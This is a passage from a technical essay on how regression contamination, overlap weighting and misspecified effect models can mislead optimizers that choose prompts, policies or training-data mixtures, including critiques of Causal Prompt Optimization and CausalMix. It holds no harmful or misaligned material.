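They then examined eight more published studies: five experiments and three observational studies of racial disparities. Race is not an action, and they treat the observational studies as descriptive comparisons, but the same algebra applies. They found evidence of contamination in none of the experiments and in two of the three observational studies, which were also the two with the most variable propensities. The standard deviation of the most variable propensity ranged from 0.02 to 0.14 across the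 experiments and from 0.24 to 0.31 across the observational studies.

In a study of young children's test scores, the coefficient for Black children relative to white children was −0.191, of which −0.042 (standard error 0.017) was contamination. In a study of police use of force, the coefficient for the Hispanic group was 0.043, the sum of −0.754 from the group's own differences and 0.797 from contamination. The contamination estimate had a standard error of 0.356, so the evidence that contamination exists is stronger than the evidence for its exact size.

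Adding context variables can make contamination worse. *Multiple Treatment Effects Regression*, R-universe's guide to the software for these methods, illustrates this with the children's test scores. When the regression controls for age, sex and socio-economic status, the coefficient for Black children is −0.257 and its own part is −0.248. Adding controls for family structure and number of siblings changes these to −0.244 and −0.204, and the contamination becomes statistically significant for all four groups. Extra variables may be needed to remove confounding, but they also let the propensities vary more.

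Nine studies are too few to show how common contamination is, especially since Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues chose one regression from each and looked for observational studies only in research on race. Still, the experiments and observational studies differ in the way the formula predicts. A company log in which staff picked actions to suit the query is more like the observational studies than the experiments.

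In a larger, AI-assisted census of 1,051 recent papers, Chen found that economists often rely on regressions whose causal interpretation is fragile. Chen also re-analyzed nine papers in detail. None of the nine regressions met the exact conditions for a causal interpretation, but eight came close under reasonable alternative assumptions. A regression that meets Chen's criterion can still rank actions wrongly, because the criterion only requires a coefficient to compare outcomes under different actions, which a contaminated coefficient also does.

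### Three remedies and what they cost

Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues offer three estimators without contamination. Each targets a different average:

- **Average effects.** Fit a separate outcome model for each action and average the predicted differences from the control over all cases, as Hazlett and Shinkre do for a single action.
- **One action at a time.** For each action, run the regression on only the cases that had that action or the control.
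- **Common weights.** Choose one set of weights over contexts and use it for every action. If all comparisons between actions matter equally, the weight on context $x$ is proportional to $1/\sum_k (1/e_k(x))$, where the sum includes the control.

In the example with two harmful actions, they give:

| Estimator | Action 1 | Action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Joint regression | +0.138 | −0.388 |
| Average effects | −0.100 | −0.500 |
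| One action at a time | −0.100 | −0.375 |
| Common weights | −0.100 | −0.592 |

All three remedies correctly show that neither action helps. They differ on action 2 because its effect varies between groups.

Average effects are relevant when deciding whether to give an action to everyone or to no one, but estimates of them can be very imprecise when some actions were rare in some contexts. The table below gives estimates from three of the re-analysed studies, with standard errors in parentheses. For the two observational studies, the estimates use only the part of the sample in which all groups can be compared.

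| Estimator | Small class (STAR) | Test scores, Black children | Police award nominations, Black group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint regression | 5.36 (0.78) | −0.191 (0.037) | −4.44 (1.15) |
| Average effects | 5.56 (0.76) | −0.231 (0.038) | +8.07 (11.92) |
| One action at a time | 5.30 (0.78) | −0.171 (0.040) | −3.20 (1.04) |
| Common weights | 5.58 (0.76) | −0.195 (0.059) | −3.27 (1.40) |

In STAR, where every type of class was reasonably common in every school, removing contamination did not make the estimates less precise. In the study of police awards, which had 620 observations, the estimator of the average effect had a standard error more than eight times as large as that of any other estimator, so an optimizer given its estimate of +8.07 would be maximizing noise.

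Average effects also depend on the outcome models. For a single yes-or-no action, Chen proves that even when the propensities are linear, no regression built from the context variables, the action and their products is guaranteed to give the average effect. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest combining the outcome models with weights based on the propensities, so that the estimate is right if either the outcome models or the propensities are right.

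For vector actions, Graham and Pinto (2018), in *Semiparametrically efficient estimation of the average linear regression function*, develop a version of the same remedy. It averages the slope vectors from separate regressions within each context:

$$E\big[V(X)^{-1}(D-e(X))\,Y\big].$$

Each context now has its own covariance matrix, so the correlations can no longer mix the components. In the example, this gives −0.2 for formality and 0 for detail, which is the true average gradient. That gradient equals the average effect of a one-unit increase in each component if every case's response is linear. However, every combination of components must vary within every context in the log. A context with 201 distinct prompts allows slopes to be estimated for at most 200 embedding components, and real embeddings often have more.

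Regressions that compare one action at a time with the control are usually the most precise, because each uses the overlap weights for that comparison, $e_0 e_k/(e_0+e_k)$, where $e_0$ and $e_k$ are the propensities of the control and of action $k$. If the standard error from such a regression is large, another weighted average of the action's effects is unlikely to have a smaller one without further assumptions.

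These regressions have a serious drawback for an optimizer, though, because each action's estimate averages over a different mix of contexts. Suppose actions 1 and 2 both had an effect of −1 in the first group and 0 in the second, with the propensities unchanged. The estimates would be −0.625 for action 1 and −0.375 for action 2, so a ranking would favour action 2 only because of where staff had used it.

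Common weights give identical actions identical scores. Because the weights are nonnegative, they also never reverse the order of two actions when one is at least as good in every context. However, a context gets almost no weight if any candidate action was rare there, and the estimates can be less precise than estimates of average effects, as they were for the children's test scores.

The list of candidate actions can therefore change the ranking. Suppose staff had also tried a third action, in place of the control, on 10% of queries in the second group but only 0.4% in the first. The first group's share of the common weights would fall from 59% to 9%. Action 2 would then score −0.089 and action 1 −0.100, so an optimizer choosing between them would pick action 2, even though its average effect over all queries is five times as harmful as action 1's. In their applications, Goldsmith-Pinkham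 and colleagues give more importance to comparisons between common actions. Doing so here would put action 2 at −0.195 and preserve the correct order.

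## When effects vary with context, which policy does a wrong model recommend?

A policy that adapts to the context needs an effect model that varies with the context. Analysts usually restrict this model to a simple form, such as a straight line or a small decision tree, which is easier to estimate and explain. If the true conditional effect does not have that form, the model converges to the closest approximation, and which approximation is closest can depend on the logging policy. Two companies with the same prompts and queries can end up with opposite policies because their staff previously chose prompts in different ways.

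### The R-learner and its weighted projection

The most direct extension of the residual regression is the R-learner, which Nie and Wager (2019) proposed in *Quasi-Oracle Estimation of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects*. It replaces the single effect $\theta$ with a function $g(X)$ and chooses the function that minimizes

$$L(g) = E\big[\big((Y - m(X)) - (D - e(X))\,g(X)\big)^2\big].$$

The first step, predicting the outcome and the action, is the same as before. The analyst can then minimize this loss with any machine learning method. The residuals account for confounding, so the second step only has to describe how the effect varies. Nie and Wager prove that, for one family of methods, errors in the first step barely slow the convergence of the second if those errors meet the usual $n^{-1/4}$ benchmark.

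To see what a restricted $g$ converges to, take a yes-or-no action and exact predictions. The outcome residual is then $(D - e(X))\tau(X)$ plus noise $\varepsilon$ that averages zero given the context and the action. Putting this into the loss gives

$$L(g) = E[\varepsilon^2] + E\big[e(X)(1-e(X))\,(\tau(X) - g(X))^2\big].$$

The noise term does not depend on $g$, so the R-learner finds the function in its class with the smallest overlap-weighted average squared distance from the true effect. This function is the projection of the true effect onto the class. If $g$ must be constant, the projection is the overlap-weighted average effect that a single coefficient estimates. The weights make no difference if $g$ can take any form, because the projection is then the true effect.

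The main alternative, the DR-learner (for "doubly robust"), first computes a score for each case:

$$\Gamma = \mu_1(X) - \mu_0(X) + \frac{D - e(X)}{e(X)(1-e(X))}\,\big(Y - \mu_D(X)\big).$$

Here $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ are the expected outcomes with and without the action, and $\mu_D$ is whichever of the two matches what the case received. Within each context, the scores average to $\tau(x)$ as long as at least one of the outcome predictions and the propensities is correct. Regressing the scores on the context gives the unweighted projection, which minimizes $E[(\tau(X)-g(X))^2]$.

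Morzywołek, Decruyenaere and Vansteelandt (2024), in *On Weighted Orthogonal Learners for Heterogeneous Treatment Effects*, show that both methods belong to one family, whose members differ only in how they weight contexts:

| Weight on a context | Where the fit is closest | Method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The whole population | DR-learner |
| $e(x)$ | Cases that received the action | Propensity-weighted DR-learner |
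| $e(x)(1-e(x))$ | Cases that could have gone either way | R-learner |

The weights can also matter when $g$ is completely flexible but isn't allowed to use all the context. For example, a company might adjust for a customer's age but forbid its policy to use it. If the policy can use only part of the context, $V$, the R-learner converges to the overlap-weighted average effect among cases with the same $V$. In the example of the harmful rollout, if the policy could not use the group, the R-learner would give +0.352 and the DR-learner would give −0.2.

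Morzywołek and colleagues defend the overlap weights much as Li, Morgan and Zaslavsky do. They are motivated by the case of renal replacement therapy, which takes over the work of the kidneys, for intensive care patients with acute kidney injury. Clinicians would never consider it for many of these patients, and the defence assumes that clinicians will keep ruling out the same patients. An optimizer that applies the fitted model to everyone needs accurate estimates for those patients too.

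### Opposite policies from the same effects

Suppose $X$ is the length of a query, rescaled so that it is uniform between −1 and 1, and the detailed prompt changes the expected score by

$$\tau(x) = x^2 - 0.25.$$

The detailed prompt helps on queries with $x$ below −0.5 or above 0.5 and hurts on those in between. The effect model is a straight line, $g(x) = a + bx$, and the policy uses the detailed prompt wherever the line is positive.

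In the first log, staff used the detailed prompt on half of the queries at every length, so all lengths have the same weight. The slope is zero because the effect is symmetric, and the intercept is the average effect, $1/3 - 1/4 = 0.083$.

In the second log, staff used the detailed prompt more on longer queries, with propensity $(1+x)/2$. The overlap weights are proportional to $1 - x^2$, which is largest for medium queries. The slope is still zero, but the weighted average of $x^2$ is now

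$$\frac{E[(1-X^2)X^2]}{E[1-X^2]} = \frac{1/3 - 1/5}{1 - 1/3} = \frac{1}{5},$$

so the intercept is $0.20 - 0.25 = -0.05$.

| Policy | Fitted effect | Uses the detailed prompt on | Policy value, relative to the plain prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-learner, propensity 1/2 | +0.083 | Every query | 0.083 |
| R-learner, propensity $(1+x)/2$ | −0.05 | No queries | 0 |
| Best linear rule | | Every query, or only one end | 0.083 |
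| Best rule of any kind | | Both ends | 0.167 |

The short and long ends each contribute +0.083 to policy value, and the middle contributes −0.083. A linear rule cannot include both ends without the middle, so its highest possible value is 0.083. The first log leads to one of the best linear rules. The second leads to a rule whose value is 0.083 lower than that of the best linear rules. More data from the second log would only make the estimate of −0.05 more precise.

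The reversal can occur even when propensities never reach 0 or 1. With a propensity of $(1+kx)/2$, the fitted effect turns negative once $k$ exceeds about 0.85, where propensities run from 8% to 92%. At $k = 0.9$, where propensities run from 5% to 95%, the fitted effect is −0.015 and the policy again avoids the detailed prompt.

Cross-validation would not reveal the problem if every candidate model were linear. Nie and Wager suggest comparing models by their R-learner loss on held-out data, but that loss has the same overlap weights. On the second log, a constant of −0.05 has a lower expected loss than +0.083 but leads to a worse policy. With enough data, the comparison would correctly favour a quadratic if the analyst had included one.

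The DR-learner's target is +0.083 under both logging policies, but it is difficult to estimate because the scores divide by $e(x)(1-e(x))$. With propensity $(1+x)/2$, their variance is infinite. At $k = 0.9$, the variance due to outcome noise is finite and about 1.6 times as large as with a propensity of one half.

This problem gets worse when the action is a sequence of decisions. Even if each of five treatment steps has a 50% chance, a particular sequence occurs only 3% of the time. In *Overlap-Weighted Orthogonal Meta-Learner for Treatment Effect Estimation over Time*, Hess, Frauen and colleagues (2025) therefore use overlap weights, which concentrate the fit on patient histories where both treatment sequences being compared were plausible. Their method outperforms earlier ones in their experiments, especially where overlap is low. However, if the model has the wrong form, its approximation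 is worst for the histories that the log covers least.

### A closer fit can give a worse policy

A misspecified model can recommend a poor policy even without the overlap weights. If the effect in the example is changed to $\tau(x) = x^2 - 0.4$ and staff randomize the prompt with equal probabilities, the R-learner and the DR-learner have the same target. The best-fitting line is flat at −0.067, so the policy never uses the detailed prompt, although a linear rule that used it on queries with $x$ above 0.63 would be worth 0.051.

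The fit and the policy disagree because they penalize different errors. Squared error counts every gap between $g$ and $\tau$, including gaps that do not affect any decision. Compared with the best rule of any kind, a policy that acts wherever $g$ is positive loses

$$E\big[\,|\tau(X)|\;1\{g(X) \text{ and } \tau(X) \text{ have different signs}\}\,\big].$$

In this formula, only errors of sign add to the loss, and each adds the size of the true effect. Where the signs differ, $|\tau(x)|$ cannot exceed $|\tau(x) - g(x)|$, so the loss is at most the square root of the average squared error. An accurate effect model therefore guarantees a good policy. When the model class is too restricted for an accurate fit, this bound is too loose to be useful. In the example, it allows a loss of up to 0.30.

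Frauen, Melnychuk and colleagues (2025), in *Treatment effect estimation for optimal decision-making*, prove that for any fixed neural network design, some true effect exists for which the best-fitting network gives a worse policy than another network of the same design. Bonvini, Kennedy and Keele (2023), in *Minimax optimal subgroup identification*, study how well one can estimate the set of cases whose effect exceeds a threshold. Their results on acting wherever the estimated effect is positive are more favourable, but, as Frauen and colleagues point out, they assume a correctly specified effect model.

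The remedy that Frauen and colleagues propose is to minimize a mixture of the two aims,

$$(1-\gamma)\,E[(\tau(X)-g(X))^2] - \gamma\,E[1\{g(X)>0\}\,\tau(X)],$$

where $\gamma$ sets the importance of policy value. In the last example, the line $g(x) = -0.036 + 0.057x$ crosses zero at 0.63 and leads to the best linear rule. Its average squared error is 0.0909, only about 2% more than the minimum of 0.0889. With $\gamma = 0.05$, this line already beats the least-squares line. It is still a poor description of the effect, though. At $x = 1$ it predicts a gain of 0.02, while the true gain is 0.6.

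In simulations with a restricted effect model, the mixed objective improved decisions but slightly reduced accuracy. Frauen and colleagues also tried it on records of an email marketing test with 64,000 customers. The estimated response rate was 14.5% under the logging policy, 17.4% when the policy followed the ordinary effect estimate, and about 18% with $\gamma = 0.98$. By these figures, the mixed objective improved on the logging policy by 24% and on the ordinary estimate by about 4%, although they describe the 24% as the improvement over the ordinary estimate. The real-data evidence is fairly weak because the 4% gain is small and comes from only five runs. The method cannot help when the effect model is flexible enough to fit the true effect.

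### When reweighting leaves the best policy unchanged

Suppose an optimizer skips the effect model and searches directly for the policy with the highest estimated value, but the estimate gives too much weight to some contexts. Kallus (2019), in *More Efficient Policy Learning via Optimal Retargeting*, shows that this can be harmless. Let $\mu_k(x)$ be the expected outcome of action $k$ in context $x$, and let $w(x)$ be any positive weights. The weighted shortfall of a policy is

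$$E\big[\,w(X)\,\big(\max_k \mu_k(X) - \mu_{\pi(X)}(X)\big)\big].$$

The weighted shortfall is zero for a policy that picks the best action in every context, and positive for any policy that does worse in a nonzero share of contexts. Changing the weights can change the size of a positive shortfall, but it cannot make it zero as long as the weights stay positive. So if the permitted class contains a policy that picks the best action in every context, that policy is optimal under every positive weighting, regardless of the number of actions.

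The estimated value can still be badly wrong. In the harmful rollout, giving the action only to group A has a value of 0.2 for the whole population, but the estimate under the overlap weights is 0.57. An optimizer free to choose any policy for the two groups would choose correctly but overestimate the gain almost threefold.

The result requires the class to contain the best policy, but it doesn't require the effect model to contain the true effect. Suppose the detailed prompt adds 1 point on queries with length above 0.5 and subtracts 0.2 points on all others, with lengths again uniform. The best policy is a single cut-off at 0.5, so a search over linear rules would find it under any positive weights. A linear effect model fitted to evenly randomized data crosses zero at −0.15. Using the detailed prompt wherever this model predicts a positive effect gains an average of 0.185 points per query,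 compared with 0.25 for the best policy. Kallus notes in an aside that a misspecified effect model can fail even in the population it was trained on because it "optimizes the wrong loss".

When no permitted policy is best in every context, the weights affect which policy the search selects. Kallus acknowledges that the search then finds the best policy for the reweighted population, which depends on how people chose actions in the log. The harmful rollout went wrong in this way, when the only options were to roll out to everyone or to no one.

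The same can happen with targeted policies. Suppose short, medium and long queries are equally common, the detailed prompt has effects of +3, −4 and +1 points on them, and the policy can use only one length cut-off. The best policy uses the detailed prompt only on short queries and gains an average of 1 point per query. If staff used that prompt on 5% of short queries and half of medium and long ones, the overlap weight is 0.0475 for short queries and 0.25 for long ones. The weighted gain is then 0.14 for short queries and 0.25 for long ones, so the search picks the policy that uses the prompt only on long queries, which gains an average of only a third of a point per query.

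Analysts accept this risk because the weights reduce noise. When outcomes are equally noisy everywhere, the weights that Kallus derives for two actions are the overlap weights. For $m$ actions with propensities $e_k(x)$, they are proportional to

$$\Big(\sum_k \frac{1}{e_k(x)} + \frac{m}{2} - 1\Big)^{-1},$$

which is close to the common weights that remove contamination.

In simulations where the class contained the best policy, these weights cut regret by about a factor of ten. They also helped in moderate-sized samples when the class was too small, and the unweighted doubly robust method did slightly better only in very large samples.

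Kallus also used data on 43,977 unemployed people in France who were assigned in an experiment to standard services or one of two intensive counselling programmes. After dropping some training cases to create confounding, Kallus learned linear policies and tested them on held-out people. Reweighting raised the average policy value by 70% for the doubly robust method and 27% for a method that divides outcomes by propensities. It made no difference to a method that relied on outcome predictions alone, which did worse than the other two.

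### A dispute about flat value surfaces

Li, Li and Luedtke (2020), in *Discussion of Kallus (2020) and Mo, Qi, and Liu (2020)*, show that reweighting can do harm when data are limited, even if the policy class contains the best policy. For policies that act above a cut-off, if the contexts around the best cut-off have little weight, moving the cut-off barely changes the weighted value, so noise can easily lead to the wrong cut-off. For a policy close to the best one, regret in the full population is approximately the weighted regret divided by the relative weight at the best cut-off. With a relative weight of 0.1, a weighted regret of 0.01 corresponds to a full-population regret of about 0.1.

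They tested this with 2,000 training cases and four kinds of log:

| Contexts around the best cut-off | Average regret without weights | Average regret with Kallus's weights |
|---|---|---|
| Poor overlap | 0.006 | 0.013 |
| Noisy outcomes | 0.004 | 0.052 |
| Good overlap | 0.053 | 0.006 |
| Similar curvature under both weightings | 0.018 | 0.018 |

In the first log, 96% of cases at the best cut-off had received the action, so these cases got less than a quarter of the average weight. Li, Li and Luedtke conclude that the choice of weights should account for how sharply the value changes near the best policy.

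Kallus (2020) accepts the mechanism in a published reply, *Rejoinder*, but doubts that anyone can yet exploit it. Kallus reran three of the four cases, multiplying the weights by different powers of the estimated effect size, and no version did well in all three. Kallus still prefers the weights that reduce noise, having no reason to expect the flat region in one population rather than the other.

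The reply also repeats a practical argument from two other discussants, Oliver Dukes and Stijn Vansteelandt, for giving less weight to cases with poor overlap. They argue that when doctors almost always choose one treatment, it is usually a good one. This is reasonable for experienced doctors, but the argument is much weaker for a company log in which staff followed a habit that nobody had tested.

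### Learning the policy directly

The doubly robust scores can also be used without fitting an effect model to them. Athey and Wager choose a class of permitted policies $\Pi$ and search it for the policy that maximizes

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n (2\pi(X_i) - 1)\,\Gamma_i.$$

Each case adds its score if the policy acts on it and subtracts its score otherwise. This is equivalent to classification in which each case's label is the sign of its score and its weight is the score's size. The search therefore penalizes only the errors that reduce policy value.

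Under conditions on the log and the class, Athey and Wager prove that the expected regret is at most of the order of

$$\sqrt{\frac{d\,S}{n}},$$

where $S$ is the variance involved in estimating the value of the best permitted policy. The complexity of the class is $d$, its Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, which is the largest number of cases that its policies can divide into "act" and "don't act" in every possible way. For linear rules in one variable, $d = 2$, because no such rule can act on both ends of a row of three cases and skip the middle one. Four times as much data halves the bound.

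The effect must be bounded but can otherwise take any form. The bound's benchmark is the best policy in $\Pi$, so for the effect $x^2 - 0.25$ it guarantees linear rules a value approaching 0.083, not the 0.167 that a more flexible rule could achieve. Athey and Wager credit an earlier result by Toru Kitagawa and Aleksey Tetenov with the main insight that one can reliably find a nearly best permitted policy without accurately modeling all the effects.

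The proof requires propensities that stay away from 0 and 1. If the other conditions hold, it covers the milder version of the log, with propensities from 5% to 95%, but not the log with propensity $(1+x)/2$. On the milder log, a linear R-learner recommends never using the detailed prompt, however many queries the log contains, while direct learning approaches the best linear value.

Several of the guarantee's other conditions matter in a large search. The guarantee applies only once $n$ is large enough, and that threshold depends on features of the problem that the analyst may not know. The complexity $d$ must grow more slowly than $\sqrt{n}$, which limits how flexible the policies can be. The search must also find the true maximum, which is hard because the problem has many local peaks. Athey and Wager caution that their results do not cover faster methods that find only an approximate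 maximum.

Learning a policy directly also leaves the analyst with less to inspect. Frauen and colleagues keep an effect model partly because a doctor can compare an estimated benefit with medical knowledge or weigh it against side effects. When treatments vary in amount, Athey and Wager's method determines who should receive a small increase, but not how large it should be.

### When a wrong model does no harm

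For a yes-or-no action without costs or limits, a wrong effect model still recommends the best policy if it gets the sign of the effect right in every context. This is true even if it exaggerates every effect tenfold or misses most of the variation between contexts.

Getting the sign wrong also does little harm where the true effect is close to zero. Suppose $\tau(x) = x^3$, with $x$ uniform between −1 and 1, and staff used the action on 10% of cases with $x$ below zero and 50% of those with $x$ above zero. The R-learner's best linear fit crosses zero at about 0.05 instead of 0. The resulting policy loses less than a millionth of a point out of a possible 0.125, even though a line describes a cubic poorly.

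If using the action has a cost $c$, the policy should use it only where $\tau(x) > c$, so a model can get the sign of every effect right and still recommend the wrong action. Suppose the true effects in two contexts are 0.30 and 0.05, and a model estimates them at 0.90 and 0.20. With no cost, the model correctly recommends the action in both contexts. At a cost of 0.10, it wrongly recommends the action in the second context, because the estimated effect exceeds the cost but the true effect does not.

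If a budget covers only some of the cases, the model has to rank contexts correctly by effect. Analysts often check this with an uplift curve, which shows the benefit as a policy reaches more people in order of their predicted effects. *Subgroup Identification and Individualized Treatment Policies* (2026), a tutorial on such methods, warns that the area under this curve measures ranking and does not directly measure how much effects vary. A model that added 0.3 to every true effect would have a perfect curve, but without a budget limit it would recommend the action to people whom the action slightly harms.

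With many actions and no constraints across contexts, the model only has to score the best action highest in each context. Ranking the other actions correctly too keeps the choice right if the best action becomes unavailable. Adding the same error to every action's score in a context does not change their order, for the same reason that subtracting a baseline does not. Errors that differ between actions can change the order, and contamination and unequal weights both produce such errors.

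## What do AI systems that optimize against effect models show?

Several recent AI systems choose prompts, training data, prices or promotions by maximizing an estimated effect. Most beat an unoptimized default in their developers' tests, and one raised sales in a live experiment. There is much less evidence that modelling effects caused these improvements. For the two systems with the most detailed results, researchers had generated the data themselves, so an effect model had almost no confounding to remove.

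### How Causal Prompt Optimization works

Chen and colleagues call their method Causal Prompt Optimization. It first fits an effect model to a data set of queries, prompts and scores:

1. An embedding model turns each query and each prompt into a vector of 768 numbers.
2. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most, shortens these vectors. For math questions, the method keeps 40 numbers per query, $x$, and 15 per prompt, $z$.
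3. Gradient boosting, which adds up many small decision trees, predicts the score and the prompt vector from the query. Subtracting these predictions leaves the residuals $\tilde Y$ and $\tilde z$.
4. A causal forest, a collection of decision trees that groups queries with similar effects, estimates the slopes $\theta(x)$ in $\tilde Y = \theta(x)'\tilde z + \varepsilon$.

The reward for a prompt is its estimated effect relative to a plain baseline prompt with vector $z_0$:

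$$\hat\tau(x,z) = \hat\theta(x)'(z - z_0).$$

The second stage searches for a prompt for each new query. A language model writes five variants of the baseline prompt, and the effect model scores them. The language model then writes five variants of each of the three best, and the search repeats this step once. Seven calls to the language model therefore produce 35 new prompts, and the method uses the one with the highest estimated effect without trying any of them on the query.

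### Small margins on three benchmarks

Chen and colleagues tested the method on math problems (MATH), chart requests (VisEval) and data analysis tasks (DABench). APE, OPRO and PromptBreeder automatically search for one good prompt for a whole task.

| | MATH | VisEval | DABench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank agreement, effect model | 0.061 | 0.128 | 0.151 |
| Rank agreement, plain predictor | 0.044 | 0.098 | 0.135 |
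| Test questions | 300 | 400 | 90 |
| Accuracy, Causal Prompt Optimization | 90.00% | 54.75% | 65.33% |
| Accuracy, best rival | 89.33% (APE) | 53.25% (APE, OPRO) | 62.33% (PromptBreeder) |
| Accuracy, baseline prompt | 88.33% | 50.25% | 54.00% |

Chen and colleagues measure rank agreement with Kendall's tau-b, which is 1 when two rankings match and around 0 when they are unrelated. They compute it across the prompts for each query and then average over queries. If half the prompts succeed on a query, a value of 0.061 means that the effect model ranks a successful prompt above a failed one about 54% of the time, compared with about 53% for the plain predictor. Agreement with the prompts' true success rates is probably higher, because the data contain only one run of each prompt on each query, and the language model's answers vary between runs.

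The method comes first on all three benchmarks, but it leads the best rival by two questions out of 300 on MATH and six out of 400 on VisEval. If each accuracy came from an independent sample, the standard error of the difference would be about 2.4 points on MATH, 3.5 on VisEval and 7.1 on DABench. All the methods answered the same questions, which should make the comparison more precise, but each lead is less than half of its standard error. The method's lead over the baseline prompt is larger.

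Chen and colleagues attribute the gains mainly to hard queries. The best support comes from DABench, where the method's accuracy on hard questions is 50% and the best rival's is 42%, but there are only 30 such questions. On the hardest MATH questions the method ties with APE at 82%, and on the hardest VisEval questions APE leads by 36% to 34%.

The comparison with rivals also doesn't isolate the reward, because Causal Prompt Optimization chooses a prompt for each query, while the automated rivals use one prompt for every query. An ablation, which changes one part of a system and keeps the rest, isolates it better. Replacing the effect model with a plain predictor of the score lowered accuracy on the hardest MATH questions from 82% to 80%, or two questions out of 100. Picking at random among the generated prompts often did worse than the baseline prompt. The reward therefore seems to filter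 out bad prompts, but there is only weak evidence that an effect model does this better than a plain predictor.

On VisEval, the result also depends on how many principal components the method keeps. Accuracy ranged from 46.75% to 54.75% across six settings, and the main result uses the best setting. Three of the six score below the best competing method's 53.25%, and two score below the baseline prompt.

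### What confounding was left to remove?

Chen and colleagues ran every query with every prompt on all three benchmarks, which gave 37,185 results on MATH. Because every prompt was tested on the same queries, query difficulty cannot make one prompt look better than another. For every query, the correct prediction of the prompt vector is the average vector, so subtracting it shifts all the prompts equally.

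The paper says the researchers controlled which prompts each query received, yet it credits the gain to separating prompt effects from query difficulty. It also says that, in practice, estimating the effect is about as hard as estimating the expected score, and about as accurate. That is difficult to reconcile with a causal explanation for the gain.

Several other explanations fit the design, but the experiments do not separate them. Query difficulty probably accounts for much of the variation in scores, so a plain predictor made of shallow trees may use most of its splits on differences between queries, which do not help to rank prompts for the same query. Subtracting the predicted score first leaves mainly the differences between prompts for the second model to fit. The effect model is also linear in the prompt vector, while a tree-based predictor changes in steps, and a linear form may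 suit a small set of prompts better. Training a plain predictor on scores minus each query's average would help to distinguish these explanations from confounding.

The results with more data do not clearly support the causal explanation either. The effect model ranked prompts worse than the plain predictor with 22,000 or 26,000 MATH results, and better with about 29,000. Chen and colleagues infer that a causal model needs enough data to disentangle confounding. A simpler explanation is that estimating 15 slopes that vary with the query takes a lot of data. They also attribute the drop in accuracy with many principal components to poor overlap, but every logged prompt in a complete grid has perfect overlap.

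DABench may be a partial exception. During the search on DABench, the method fills in the query before it embeds a prompt, so the prompt vector also describes the query. If the training data had the same format, residualizing would remove the query information from the vector. Yet rank agreement improved least on DABench, by 12%, compared with 38% on MATH and 31% on VisEval.

The grid gives every query the same weight and the same correlations between prompt components, so the error in the example of formality and detail cannot occur. With unlimited data and a forest flexible enough to treat each query separately, the slopes converge to the best linear fit to that query's expected scores across the logged prompts. The linear form limits how good a reward this fit can be, and the search then applies the fit to prompts that are not in the log.

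### What happens when the search writes new prompts?

As with a single amount, a linear reward has no peak. The slopes depend on the query but not on the prompt, so their direction is the same in every round, even after the search passes the point where the true benefit ends.

In these experiments, the small number of candidates limits the damage. Suppose the estimated and true gains of 35 candidates are jointly normal with a correlation of only 0.1. The candidate with the highest estimate then has an expected true gain about 0.2 standard deviations above the mean, so even a weak ranking can be useful in a small search. Chen and colleagues present the ability to score thousands of candidates as an advantage of the method, but they tested only 35 per query. A larger search is more likely to find prompts far outside the log.

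The prompt vector also leaves out much of the prompt. Two prompts with the same 15 numbers get the same reward, even if one contains a wrong calculation. On MATH, the worked examples in the logged prompts came from the benchmark, but the language model can write its own during the search, so the training data contain little evidence about what a mistaken example does. Better labels for the components would not solve this, and the existing labels are weak. On VisEval, Chen and colleagues compared the components with seven readable features of prompts, and the strongest correlation they cite is 0.179. They also cite one of 0.137, but with 201 prompts, ten components and seven features, chance would produce three or four correlations at least that large.

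Schweisthal, Frauen and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Policy Improvement from Observational Data*, give a formula for the loss that can occur when a system optimizes a simplified description of a text and then generates new text to match. Let $c$ be a category of text, such as "prompts with worked examples", and let $m(x,a)$ be the expected outcome of text $a$ in context $x$. If the old system writes texts with distribution $\mu$ and the new generator with distribution $\kappa$, the difference is

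$$\Delta(x,c) = E_{a \sim \kappa(\cdot \mid x,c)}[m(x,a)] - E_{a \sim \mu(\cdot \mid x,c)}[m(x,a)].$$

The deployment gap is this difference averaged over the contexts and categories that the policy uses. Suppose that in the log, prompts with worked examples led to correct answers 70% of the time and plain prompts 60%. The estimated gain from choosing worked examples is then 10 points. If the new generator writes poor examples and its prompts lead to correct answers only 55% of the time, the policy does 5 points worse than plain prompts, even though the estimate for the category was exactly right for the logged prompts.

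Their method, PolicyLift, closes the gap by drawing texts from the old system until one has the chosen category. The texts within each category then have the same distribution as in the log, so the category has exactly the same value. A category that the old system produces 5% of the time takes 20 draws on average. PolicyLift predicts outcomes for each category instead of residualizing, so its results do not show whether the residual method works. In a benchmark with simulated user responses, it raised the average reward from 0.103 to 0.236. In a test with generated headlines, the gain over the old system was 0.048 when the learned categories occurred in similar contexts, but only 0.006 when the method chose categories solely to predict the outcome.

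In exchange for its guarantee, PolicyLift cannot search for the best text within a category and needs continued access to the old system. Causal Prompt Optimization can write new prompts freely but has no similar guarantee.

### CausalMix and the mixture of training data

Tang and colleagues use an effect model to decide how much of each kind of data to include when fine-tuning a language model. They trained a small model (0.5 billion parameters) 512 times, each time on 100,000 examples drawn in different proportions from five domains: coding, math, instruction following, factual knowledge and safety. The outcome is the average score on a set of development benchmarks. The context is three statistics of the training data, which measure how predictable the text is, how well written it is, and how much uncertainty its reasoning involves.

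The action in CausalMix is a vector with one log share per domain, $z_k = \log(T_k + \epsilon)$, where the small constant $\epsilon$ avoids the logarithm of zero. CausalMix assumes that the expected score is approximately $g(x) + \theta(x)'z$. It residualizes the score and the log shares, then fits the slopes $\theta(x)$ with a causal forest that minimizes the R-learner's loss.

The analytical version of CausalMix computes the mixture from the slopes with a formula. If every slope $\theta_k$ is positive, it maximizes $\sum_k \theta_k \log T_k$ over shares $T_k$ that add up to one. At the maximum, moving a little of the budget between two domains must leave the score unchanged, so $\theta_k/T_k$ is the same for every domain. Each share is therefore the domain's slope divided by the sum of the slopes. Domains with negative slopes get nothing. The search version instead scores 100,000 random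 mixtures and averages the 100 with the highest predictions. Both versions use the slopes estimated for the full data pool, and CausalMix trains models with up to 7 billion parameters (7B) on the resulting mixtures.

### Where CausalMix wins and loses

The first version of the paper gives these average scores, which include a separate set of benchmarks that the effect model never used:

| Model and number of examples | Benchmarks | Analytical version | Search version | Best baseline |
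|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B, 100,000 | Development | 29.91 | 27.85 | 29.74 (DoReMi) |
| 0.5B, 400,000 | Development | 33.41 | 30.71 | 32.63 (DMO) |
| 0.5B, 800,000 | Development | 33.94 | 32.81 | 32.04 (DMO) |
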